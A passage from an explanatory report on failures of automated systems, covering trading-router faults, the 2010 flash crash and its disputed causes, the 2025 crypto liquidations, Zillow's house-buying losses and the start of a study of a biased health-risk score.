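An earlier fault at Citigroup was closer to Knight's. In January 2021, staff turned off a check in the bank's order router because another system already performed it. Because of a software bug, this also turned off a separate control that blocked duplicate child orders. Four months later, the router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock, 1,066,493 in all, before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem first, and Citigroup's monitoring staff received no warning because the control that should have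 produced one was off.

### What outsiders saw, and what the records added

Outsiders had detailed data on Knight's trades within hours. The blog post *Nanex* (2012) reproduces a passage in which the market-data firm Nanex reported that its alarms had gone off for hundreds of stocks at the open, and that several of those stocks kept trading more than 100 times a second. Nanex saw a program repeatedly buying Exelon shares at the higher quoted price and selling them at the lower one. International Business Times quotes Nanex's estimate that the program lost about 15 cents on each pair of trades, some 40 times a second.

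Nanex concluded that Knight had accidentally released a program for testing its new software. In a post republished by Durden, a pseudonymous financial blogger, Nanex argued that a test program would not need to track how many shares it held, which would explain why the trading continued. Nanex interpreted two brief drops in trading, at 9:48 and 9:52, as signs that Knight had restarted the system with the test program still in it.

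Nanex was right to look for a program that kept no count of its trades. But a test program and Power Peg without its counter could produce much the same trades, and only Knight's records could show which one had been running. An early Wall Street Journal account, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*, was less specific than Nanex's theory but correct in reporting that the program seemed to be sending duplicate orders.

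The SEC had access to the code and records, so it could identify the server, the function and the changes made in 2003 and 2005. The failed repair is also unusually good evidence for the SEC's explanation. If the cause was old code responding to the reused flag, putting that code back on the other seven servers should have spread the fault to them, and it did. The repair was an accidental test of the cause, because the team changed the software while orders of the same kind kept arriving.

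An investigator could confirm each step by sending the 212 orders to an isolated copy of the eighth server, then repeating the test with the counter restored. The server should trade without stopping in the first test and stop at the right number of shares in the second. The SEC's order doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't give the time when Knight removed the new code, so readers can't tell how much of the loss came from the original fault and how much from the attempted repair. If Knight kept logs of which server sent each child order, an investigator could use them to divide the loss between the two.

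Logs are less useful for explaining why people acted as they did. Kitchen Soap argues that listing what Knight's staff failed to do doesn't explain what they did, because people act on what they know and are trying to achieve at the time. To find out why the team suspected the new code, an investigator would have to ask them what they could see on their screens that morning and what they thought it meant.

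## The stock market flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the whole American stock market plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. In *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) put the value that vanished for a few minutes at $1 trillion. Investors were already worried that day about Greek debt and the British election, but no news could explain both the sudden fall and the recovery. Unlike Knight Capital's loss, which came from a fault inside one firm, the crash has never been traced to a broken program.

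### How prices fell and recovered

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 573 points in about five minutes. Most of the figures below come from *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010), which the SEC's chairman at the time gave to Congress five days after the crash. The E-mini is a contract that tracks the S&P 500, a broader share index.

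| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The Dow is down 161 points, about 1.5% |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| 2:42 | The Dow reaches 10,445.84, down 3.9% |
| 2:45:28 | E-mini trading stops for five seconds |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches 9,872.57, down 9.16% |
| About 2:48 | The Dow is back at 10,415.65 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is close to its level before the fall |
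| 4:00 | The Dow closes at 10,520.32, down 3.2% |

Some individual shares fell much further. Procter & Gamble fell by about 37%, and one share that opened and closed above $40 traded at a penny during the day. More than a quarter of exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of investments but trade like single shares, temporarily lost over half their value.

The penny trades happened because of how exchanges match orders. An exchange keeps an order book, which lists traders' offers to buy and sell, with prices and quantities. Market makers are traders who offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. In 2010, a market maker that didn't want to trade could place a stub quote, which is an offer at a price nobody expected the market to reach, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Suppose the book contains offers to buy 300 shares at $40.00, 200 at $39.50, and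 the rest only at a stub quote of $0.01. A market order to sell 600 shares, which accepts the best available price however low, would sell the last 100 for a penny each. Many small investors also had stop-loss orders, which turn into market orders when a price falls to a chosen level, so falling prices led to more selling.

The exchanges cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% above or below the last price at or before 2:40. According to CFTC and SEC (2010) slides, this affected 326 securities, almost 70% of them exchange-traded funds. A sale at 55% below the earlier price stood, and the seller had to accept the loss.

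### The official account

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published their explanation that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The report places the start of the crash in the E-mini, an index future. An index future is a contract whose value rises and falls with a share index, so a trader can bet on the whole market, or insure against a fall, without trading shares in hundreds of companies. One E-mini contract is worth $50 times the level of the S&P 500, which at the time came to somewhat over $50,000.

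The mutual fund company was selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The company chose these settings. The CFTC explains elsewhere that an investor picks such a program from a drop-down menu and sets limits such as the largest share of volume it may take. In the previous 12 months, the company had made another sale at least as large, using a method that also took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, while the one on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

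High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They hold only small positions, so they soon began to sell. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, while increasing their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the seller's program sold faster. The program used volume as a proxy for liquidity, the amount that traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, but volume was rising while liquidity disappeared. By 2:45:28, the offers to buy in the E-mini's order book covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

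Other traders spread the fall to the stock market through arbitrage. They bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, or funds that track the S&P 500, to profit from the price gap. Such trading normally keeps prices in different markets in line.

Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of stop-loss orders would push the price outside a preset range, which was six index points for the E-mini. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading restarted with an auction, and the price stabilised and then rose.

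The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or 2,700 a minute. If it sold the remaining 40,000 by 2:51, when it stopped, it sold about 7,300 a minute after the pause, while prices were rising. So the program's selling can't explain the fall by itself, and the number of buyers present mattered at least as much.

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades had disrupted the market. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) read the official report as showing that "there was no one culprit". The two commissions expressed no view on their staffs' conclusions.

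### Selling a fixed share of a growing volume

A small example shows how resales can speed up such a program. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. Each contract it sells then changes hands a further *k* times among fast traders before it reaches someone who keeps it, so it adds 1 + *k* to the volume. If *V* is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

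10,000 + 0.09 × (1 + *k*) × *V*.

Volume is 10,000 in the minute before the program starts. The table gives the number of contracts the program then sells:

| Minute | No resales | 4 resales each | 9 resales each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,710 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,439 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 3,095 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 3,686 |
| Eventually | 989 | 1,636 | 9,000 |

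With nine resales, the program eventually sells nine times as fast as it would with none, although the number of people who want to own the contracts hasn't changed. The multiplier in the formula is 0.09 × (1 + *k*). If it is below 1, the pace levels off. With 11 or more resales, it is above 1, and the pace keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts. The two Amazon sellers' repricing programs had the same kind of loop in prices.

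The example assumes every resale happens within a minute and leaves out the price. It shows how the loop could work, but the loop's strength on 6 May depended on how often each contract changed hands.

### What the fast traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. Their records identify the buyer's and seller's accounts for each trade, with more than 15,000 accounts in all. They sorted the accounts by behaviour on the three earlier days, looking for traders who bought and sold all day but held little. They called the 16 most active of these traders High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

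None of these traders could absorb the sale. As a group, the High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, longer-term investors sold 33,944 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. Another group of traders bought most of the difference, and they may have been able to hold more because they were selling shares at the same time.

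The researchers then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price on the earlier days, and checked whether that relationship changed during the crash. It changed significantly for Market Makers during the fall, but not for High Frequency Traders. The Market Makers' change fits the theory that traders with limited capacity become reluctant to buy more as their risks grow.

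High Frequency Traders could still affect prices while trading as usual. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34% of the sales that took up existing offers to buy. Their share was 55% in the last 100 contracts before the highest price offered by buyers fell, and 15% in the first 100 afterwards. They were good at selling just before prices fell. This costs slower traders a little on an ordinary day, but may do more damage when few offers to buy are left. Shortly before the five-second pause, High Frequency Traders rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further.

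In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of others. In the later version, they draw no causal conclusion from the link between holdings and prices, because each affects the other. Their data also complicate the official account of contracts circulating among high-frequency traders. These traders' share of volume was 29% that day, down from 34% on the earlier days. They traded more than usual, since total volume more than doubled, but other traders increased their trading proportionally more. These figures cover the whole day, so they can't show what happened in those 14 seconds.

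### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on arbitrage. American shares trade on many exchanges, and investors can buy the S&P 500 through futures or a fund called SPY. When arbitrage works, a seller in one market can in effect sell to buyers in all of them, because arbitrageurs buy there and sell elsewhere. If arbitrage fails, the seller can reach only the buyers in that market, and a sale that all the markets together could have absorbed pushes the local price down sharply.

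Just before the crash, prices of the same stock on different exchanges moved out of line, and the stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, call their evidence "suggestive". A shortage of buyers could have both disrupted arbitrage and pushed prices down, in which case the breakdown in arbitrage would be a symptom rather than the cause of the crash.

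Schapiro's testimony describes one way the links might have weakened. Just before the steep fall, two exchanges stopped sending orders to a third because they believed its systems had a problem. The third exchange denied having one. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in stocks whose prices moved too far. Some argued that this sent orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought it attracted buyers.

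Researchers also disagreed about how the seller traded. Nanex, the market-data firm that studied Knight's trades, argued that the selling program had only placed offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which would make it unlikely to have pushed the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders.

### Was there a warning?

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara thought the danger had been building for hours. They had developed a warning measure called VPIN, which estimates how one-sided trading has become. One-sided trading can mean that some traders know something the market makers don't. Market makers who keep losing to better-informed traders, a problem called adverse selection, may withdraw. If adverse selection was severe by 2:30, the sale of 75,000 contracts hit a market that was already vulnerable to failure.

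To calculate VPIN, the three researchers divide trading into buckets of equal volume, about 40,000 contracts each, instead of equal lengths of time. In the original version, all the trades in a given minute count as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. VPIN is the average imbalance over many buckets, where a bucket's imbalance is the difference between buying and selling divided by the bucket's size. The researchers reported that VPIN had reached its highest level in the history of the E-mini by 2:30 p.m.

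Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, couldn't reproduce that record. They found that VPIN was high before the crash but peaked only afterwards. In data going back to January 2008, VPIN had exceeded its level at 2:30 on the day of the crash on 26 earlier days, roughly once a month.

They also argued that heavy trading raises VPIN automatically. Suppose each minute's trades are equally likely to be counted as all buying or all selling, so there is no real imbalance. If 1,000 contracts trade each minute, a bucket of 40,000 spans 40 minutes, buying and selling mostly cancel out, and the imbalance averages about 0.13. If 10,000 contracts trade each minute, the bucket spans only four minutes, and the average roughly triples to 0.38 solely because of the higher volume.

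In a 2014 rejoinder, also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara called the critique incorrect and said that independent research had refuted it. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), Andersen and Bondarenko replied that this research showed only that high VPIN readings tend to precede large price swings. Large swings tend to follow other large swings, so any measure that rises with current swings will seem to predict future ones. When they controlled for current swings, a later version of VPIN added nothing to the forecast. At 2 p.m. on the day of the crash, that version was only near the top 20% of its past values, while a common index of expected price swings, measured relative to its average over the previous month, was near the top 1%.

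The critique convincingly rebuts the claim that a single measure, VPIN, had shown a crash was coming. The market could still have been fragile, and several simpler measures showed unusual stress that afternoon.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them as the price moved, so that they suggested heavy selling but rarely resulted in a trade. On the day of the crash, according to the government, these orders at times made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the E-mini order book. The CFTC said they had contributed to an imbalance in the order book that was one of the conditions for the crash.

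Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. The plea established that he had manipulated the market, but no court had to decide how much his orders contributed to the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days when the market didn't crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40, several minutes before prices hit their lowest point. If his orders were holding the price down, removing them should have helped it recover, unless they had already driven buyers away.

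Researchers who later examined the entire order book, millisecond by millisecond, thought it highly unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash. They also warned that any claim about its causes needs serious disclaimers.

### What counts as a cause?

The account-level records are unusually good and show who traded with whom, but they left room for all these explanations. This is partly because Kirilenko and colleagues had only completed trades. Sarao designed his spoofing orders not to become trades, and an offer that a buyer cancels because the market looks dangerous doesn't appear in such data either. The records also cover only one market, so they can't show whether links to other markets had failed.

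Order-book data fills some of these gaps, but replaying the afternoon of 6 May without the Waddell & Reed program would not reliably show what the program caused. Every other trader's orders were partly a response to the falling price, so they would have been different without the program. By contrast, an investigator could replay Knight's 212 orders on a copy of the faulty server, because those orders would be the same whatever the server did. A proper test of 6 May would need a model of how thousands of traders and programs react, and the result would depend on that model.

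"Cause" can therefore only mean something like a condition without which prices would have fallen much less, and several conditions could fit that definition at once. A price limit on the selling program would probably have stopped or slowed it, and would have been an easy precaution. More buyers, or arbitrage that kept working, might have let the market absorb the sale anyway. The five-second pause in trading comes closest to an experiment, since prices stabilised when trading resumed even though the program kept selling. That supports the view that the market was short of buyers rather than reacting to new information about companies. But there was only one pause, and prices might have been about to stabilise anyway.

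The crash had no obvious single root cause, because most of the choices involved were reasonable by themselves. Selling in proportion to volume is a standard way to avoid overwhelming a market, and market makers who keep their holdings small are less likely to go bankrupt. These choices did harm in combination. The most likely mistake was leaving a price limit out of the selling program, and that was dangerous mainly because of what the other programs did.

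### Trading halts since 2010

The American stock market had circuit breakers, rules that stop all trading after a large fall, but they didn't operate on 6 May. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the Dow fell by at most 9.16%. Under the rules of the time, even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m.

Regulators focused first on individual stocks. In June 2010, the SEC and the exchanges began pausing trading in the largest companies' shares for five minutes whenever a share's price moved 10% within five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes later that year. In 2013, the exchanges began to replace the pauses with a system called limit up-limit down. It blocks trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, so a $40 share can no longer suddenly trade at a penny. For large companies, the band is usually 5% either side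 during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The market-wide rules for halting trading also changed in 2013. They are now based on the S&P 500, and a 7% fall in the index before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes. The new rule would have applied on 6 May 2010, when the S&P 500 was down by more than 8% at its lowest point. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

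Pausing trading one stock at a time can itself cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the market opened sharply lower and exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. An arbitrageur who can't trade a fund, or some of the shares it holds, can't safely correct its price. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right about the importance of arbitrage, uncoordinated pauses can cause the same breakdown in arbitrage that occurred in 2010.

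### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency markets have many separate exchanges and no common circuit breaker, so they provide a test of these ideas. Many traders there borrow most of the money they invest. A trader with $10,000 might hold $100,000 of Bitcoin, and a 10% fall would wipe out her own money. To protect the exchange from a loss, its program sells her Bitcoin before that happens, which is called a liquidation. The forced sale pushes the price down and can trigger the next trader's liquidation, even though each program is protecting its exchange as intended.

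On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell steeply. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations within a day, the largest total it had recorded. Unlike the 2010 crash, this drop began with real news, but forced selling made it much larger.

Two details closely resemble the 2010 crash. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, dropped to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. The broken-links explanation predicts such a gap when arbitrageurs can't move money between markets fast enough. Some other tokens on Binance briefly traded at almost nothing, which the company attributed to a lack of buyers and to old offers still in its order book, some from 2019. Those offers had the same effect as the stub quotes in 2010.

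Some traders blamed Binance for starting the collapse, because it accepted USDe as security for loans and valued it at its own exchange's price. Binance replied that the wider market hit its low at about 9:20 p.m. UTC, and that USDe fell sharply only after 9:36. If those times are right, the fall in USDe added to the losses but didn't start the crash. Binance had an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can check the times against public price records. It also paid about $283 million to compensate customers who had used USDe and two similar tokens as security.

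## Zillow's automated house buying

In the third quarter of 2021, the American property website Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November, Zillow announced that it was closing Zillow Offers, its house-buying business, and cutting about a quarter of its staff. Zillow (2021) explained that it had bought houses for more than it now expected to sell them for.

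This looked irrational because few companies had more data on American house prices. It also seemed strange that Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million by the end of the year, mostly on houses it hadn't yet bought, but it had already signed contracts to buy them. It is harder to establish why Zillow had offered too much.

### From an estimate to an offer

Zillow Offers, which opened in 2018, was an iBuyer, or "instant buyer". An iBuyer uses software to make a quick offer on a house, then repairs and resells it. The seller pays a fee and avoids a long wait for a buyer.

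Zillow's shareholders later sued the company and described how it priced houses (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022). They said Zillow started from the Zestimate, the estimate of current value that its website shows for over 100 million homes. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate for the particular house, and other models then predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. From February 2021, they said, Zillow based its initial offers in some markets on the Zestimate, without a pricing expert.

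Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors on the day of the closure that the business had depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. It was supposed to make money from buying and selling houses without betting on the market. Zillow had aimed to keep its return within two percentage points of breaking even, or $6,400 either way on a $320,000 house (Zillow, 2021). It made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth.

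In the third quarter, Zillow wrote down its unsold houses by $304 million, cutting their recorded value to what it expected to get for them after selling costs. That figure was also a forecast, and Zillow later reported smaller losses on its houses than it had expected that autumn. The Real Deal (2022) put the average loss at about $25,000 per house sold, before interest. In all of 2021, according to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, the company sold 15,436 houses, wrote down $407.9 million and lost $881 million before tax in the division that included Zillow Offers.

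### A forecast for a faster market

Barton blamed the unpredictability of house prices. The finance chief, Allen Parker, gave investors a more specific account. Early in 2021, prices rose faster than Zillow's models predicted. After doing well in the first quarter, Zillow decided to buy more houses. Prices kept rising in the second half of the year, but much more slowly, and Zillow found that it had paid too much.

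A firm can lose money this way even in a rising market. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 today and the model predicts that its value will grow by 1.5% a month, as it has recently. The house should then sell for about $323,000 after five months, so the firm pays $310,000. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the house sells for only about $307,600, and the firm loses $2,400 before counting repairs.

Parker was describing distribution shift, which is a change, after a program is built, in the cases it handles or in how outcomes depend on them. In June 2021, Zillow upgraded the Zestimate to react more quickly to market trends. A quicker reaction helps estimate what a house is worth today, but doesn't help predict whether the trend will last until the house is sold.

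Delays made forecasting harder. Zillow couldn't find enough workers to renovate its houses, and many sales slipped from the third quarter to the fourth. A forecast made for a sale in October is less reliable for one in December, and the firm pays interest and taxes while it waits to sell.

Zillow's profitable second quarter is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the models always overestimated prices, because a constant error should have hurt the company then too. Barton also said the forecasts had missed in both directions. But the return on a house depends on fees, repairs and the final offer as well as the forecast, so a profitable quarter can't rule out a small, persistent error.

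### How an unbiased forecast loses money on every purchase

Two houses might be identical in everything the model can measure, but one is worth $340,000 and the other $300,000 because it is dark and has noisy neighbours. Its owner knows this, but the firm relies on the model and offers $320,000 for both. The owner of the better house refuses because she can get more on the open market, and the owner of the worse one accepts. If this happens on every street, the firm overpays by $20,000 for every house it buys, even though the model's forecasts are right on average.

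This is adverse selection, which also worried market makers in the flash crash. The usual way to test a forecast would miss it:

| | Forecast | True value | Forecast minus value |
|---|---|---|---|
| House the firm buys | $320,000 | $300,000 | +$20,000 |
| House the firm doesn't buy | $320,000 | $340,000 | −$20,000 |
| Average of both | $320,000 | $320,000 | 0 |

The firm makes or loses money only on the houses it buys, so it needs to know the error on those. Zillow's annual report puts the Zestimate's median error at 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes, but these figures cover homes in general. The $20,000 error in the example is 6% to 7% of the house's value, which would be quite ordinary for a home not yet on the market. A visit from a pricing expert should have caught some of these errors.

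Sellers also value speed. If the owner of the better house would give up $25,000 for a quick, certain sale, she will also accept $320,000, and the firm breaks even on the two houses. So adverse selection does the most damage when the model's errors are larger than the discount sellers will accept. The firm can protect itself by offering only $300,000, but then it will buy fewer houses, and mostly the worse ones.

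In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (2020), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues modelled this trade-off mathematically. A firm that sells speed has to value houses quickly, which makes its valuations less accurate and gives owners more chances to profit from its mistakes. Software helps, but mainly with houses that are easy to value and quick to resell. They suggest that dealers are more common in the car market because cars are more alike, are easier to price and can be moved to buyers.

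The behaviour of real iBuyers fits this account. In a 2022 version of the paper, Buchak and colleagues report that iBuyers earned a 5% spread between their buying and selling prices and chose markets where houses sell easily and automated valuations are accurate. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the researchers, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just above 5% can be enough to attract problem houses and make an iBuyer's market share collapse. That threshold comes from the mathematical model and can't be compared directly with the Zestimate's median error.

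The paper first appeared in December 2020, 11 months before Zillow gave up. Another of its authors, Amit Seru, wasn't surprised by the closure, according to Stanford GSB. But the paper's data end in 2018. It gives a good reason to think that automated house buying is fragile, but it doesn't show why Zillow's results collapsed when they did, since owners also knew more than the model in the spring of 2021, when Zillow was making money on its houses.

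Adverse selection could explain the collapse only if it suddenly got worse. That may have happened, because owners could have noticed their local market cooling before the models' estimates reflected it. An out-of-date offer would then have been most attractive where prices had slowed the most. Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it, so those who accepted could have differed a lot from the rest, but the public figures don't show whether they did.

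### Did managers raise the offers?

Some press accounts from 2021 blamed Zillow's managers as well as its models. Bloomberg (2021) reported that Zillow had raised its offers as it pursued a goal of buying 5,000 houses a month by 2024. It described a house in Tolleson, Arizona, whose owner had discussed listing it for around $390,000. Zillow paid him about $412,000, made light repairs and listed it two weeks later for $387,000. One house can't show whether the model or a manager chose the price.

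Fortune (2021) reported that analysts at Bank of America checked more than 300 houses that Zillow was selling. In Austin, the prices Zillow had paid implied that the houses had gained an average of 27% a year since they last sold, while prices across the city had risen by an average of 6% a year over five years. This is weak evidence that Zillow overpaid, because prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic and a house last sold in 2020 could have gained far more than the five-year average.

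The complaint in the shareholders' lawsuit, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz, alleges that managers thought the model's prices were too low for the market and were causing Zillow to miss its purchase targets. Under a programme called Project Ketchup, managers allegedly added increases, called "overlays", to the prices that the model and the pricing analysts had suggested. According to the complaint, these raised offers by an average of 4% to 8% between about the start of June and August 2021. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes the alleged increases as up to 7%.

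These are allegations, which the court had to assume were true when it refused to dismiss most of the case in 2022. Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the dispute as one about manual adjustments to improve the algorithms' accuracy, and maintains that Zillow closed the business because it couldn't predict prices well enough.

The alleged increases of 4% to 8% are large enough to explain the average loss of $25,000. Zillow's sales in the third quarter averaged about $387,000 a house, so the increases would be roughly $15,000 to $31,000. But a sharp slowdown in prices could have caused a loss of the same size.

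Raising offers also changes who accepts them. In the two-house example, a 7% increase lifts both offers to $342,400, and both owners now accept. The firm loses $42,400 on the worse house and $2,400 on the better one, so its total loss rises from $20,000 to $44,800. But the model's forecasts for the houses the firm bought are now right on average, because the better house is among them. An investigator who looked only at the final offers would blame the model for an overpayment that managers had added.

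The managers' reasoning might still have been sound at first. If the model was lagging behind a fast-rising market in June, adding a few per cent could have made its prices more accurate, but doing so would have been a mistake once growth slowed. So Parker's account and the shareholders' could both be partly right.

### What the offer records would show

To separate the explanations, an investigator would need the model's forecast for each house, every adjustment to it, the final offer and the seller's answer. The investigator would also need the eventual sale prices of the houses whose owners refused, many of which are public. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

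| Explanation | Houses Zillow bought | Houses whose owners refused | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts wrong on average | Sell below the model's forecast | Also sell below it | Similar errors in earlier quarters |
| Distribution shift | Sell below the forecast | Also sell below it | Errors grow when and where price growth slows |
| Adverse selection | Sell below the forecast | Sell above it | The gap remains when the market is steady |
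| Managers raised offers | Sell close to the forecast | Sell close to it | Final offers are higher than the forecast justifies |

Houses whose owners refused Zillow's offer matter most for detecting adverse selection, because without them it looks the same as a model that overestimates every house. They are an imperfect check, since some owners never sell and others renovate first or wait for a better season. Prices from Zillow's closing months could also mislead, because the company was selling thousands of houses in a hurry, including about 2,000 to a single large landlord. Sales from before November 2021 would be a fairer test.

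Managers could also have cut the safety margin, the gap between what the firm expects to sell a house for and what it will pay. This would not change the forecasts or appear in the records as an overlay. An investigator could detect it by comparing the gap between forecast and offer before and after the push to buy more houses.

Zillow's decision to buy more houses increased its loss, regardless of why it overpaid. The write-down works out to about $31,000 for each house Zillow bought in the third quarter. If it had bought only 3,800 houses, as in the second quarter, and overpaid by the same average amount, the write-down would have been about $119 million instead of $304 million.

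### Rivals in the same months

Outsiders do not have Zillow's internal records, but they can compare it with its rivals. Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, and the smaller Offerpad were buying houses in many of the same cities. If slowing price growth were the whole explanation, both should have suffered about as badly as Zillow.

The slowdown affected the whole industry. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median markup on houses iBuyers resold fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third, and that the typical house sold at a loss in several cities. The figure includes Zillow's own houses, so if Zillow did worse than its rivals, it overstates how badly they did.

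Opendoor bought more houses than Zillow in the third quarter of 2021 but reported a net loss of $57 million, while Zillow's house-buying division lost $422 million before tax. Neither Opendoor nor Offerpad closed. Redfin, another property website with a small iBuying business, began lowering its offers in March 2021 because it correctly expected price growth to slow that summer. According to RealTrends (2021), the division that included this business roughly broke even in the third quarter.

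Zillow also expanded much faster than the other iBuyers. *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021) estimates that iBuyers bought about 15,000 houses in the second quarter and 28,000 in the third. Excluding Zillow's purchases, the totals are about 11,000 and 18,000, a rise of roughly 60%, while Zillow's purchases rose by more than 150%.

This comparison is good evidence that something particular to Zillow made its losses worse, but it can't show whether that was a poorer model, higher offers or a different mix of houses. The rivals' results also weren't independent of Zillow's. An owner with offers from both Zillow and Opendoor would normally take the higher one, so if Zillow was overbidding, it would have bought some of the houses that would otherwise have been Opendoor's worst purchases.

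Timing may also have made Opendoor look better at forecasting than it was. In 2022, mortgage rates rose sharply, prices fell in many of Opendoor's cities, and the company lost about $1.4 billion. Redfin closed its house-buying business that November. A firm that avoided Zillow's losses in 2021 had therefore not necessarily solved the forecasting problem.

### The business and the lawsuit since 2021

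Opendoor survived, but in both 2023 and 2024 it bought fewer than half as many houses as in 2021. According to Piskorski's article, there is still a place for iBuyers where houses are new, standardised and easy to resell. That is a much smaller business than Barton had in mind when he set a target of $20 billion in annual revenue. He told investors in 2021 that Zillow could probably fix its forecasts in most markets, but he couldn't accept the amount of money it would have to risk on them at 10 or 20 times the size.

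The shareholders' case was still running in 2026. Jaeger (2026), the lead plaintiff, argues in *Brief in Opposition* that Zillow misled investors in August 2021 by crediting its surge in purchases to better pricing models. Lower courts had allowed Jaeger to sue on behalf of other shareholders, and Zillow asked the Supreme Court to intervene. Zillow's petition concerned the standard for allowing such a group claim and didn't ask the court to assess the allegations (Real Estate News, 2026).

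On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), published by WLF, a legal group that had supported Zillow. The group claim can therefore go ahead. A trial could bring out records of how Zillow set its offers, but the court would have to decide whether Zillow misled its shareholders, and it could do that without working out how much each cause contributed to the loss.

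## A health-risk score that understated Black patients' needs

American health systems used a program's risk scores to choose patients for extra care. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. This looked irrational to anyone who assumed that the score measured sickness, because it put healthier people ahead of sicker ones. The program's forecasts were accurate, but it did harm because it forecast the wrong quantity.

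The extra care came from high-risk care management programmes, which offer people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments with their doctors. Places are expensive, so health systems use scores to help decide who gets them. By industry estimates, scores of this kind cover about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

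### How the score chose patients

The program forecast each patient's total medical costs for the coming year, and this forecast determined the risk score. It used the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but it did not use race. The quantity a model learns to predict is called its target, or label. Cost was a convenient target because sicker people usually receive more care and insurers already have the bills, but it was only a proxy for how much care patients needed.

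The study used records from a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

The researchers who studied the health-risk score also had its inputs, its target, and the patients' later bills and medical records, far more information than the researchers who compared Instacart's prices had.

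### Sicker at the same score

The researchers counted active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, in Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, about 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

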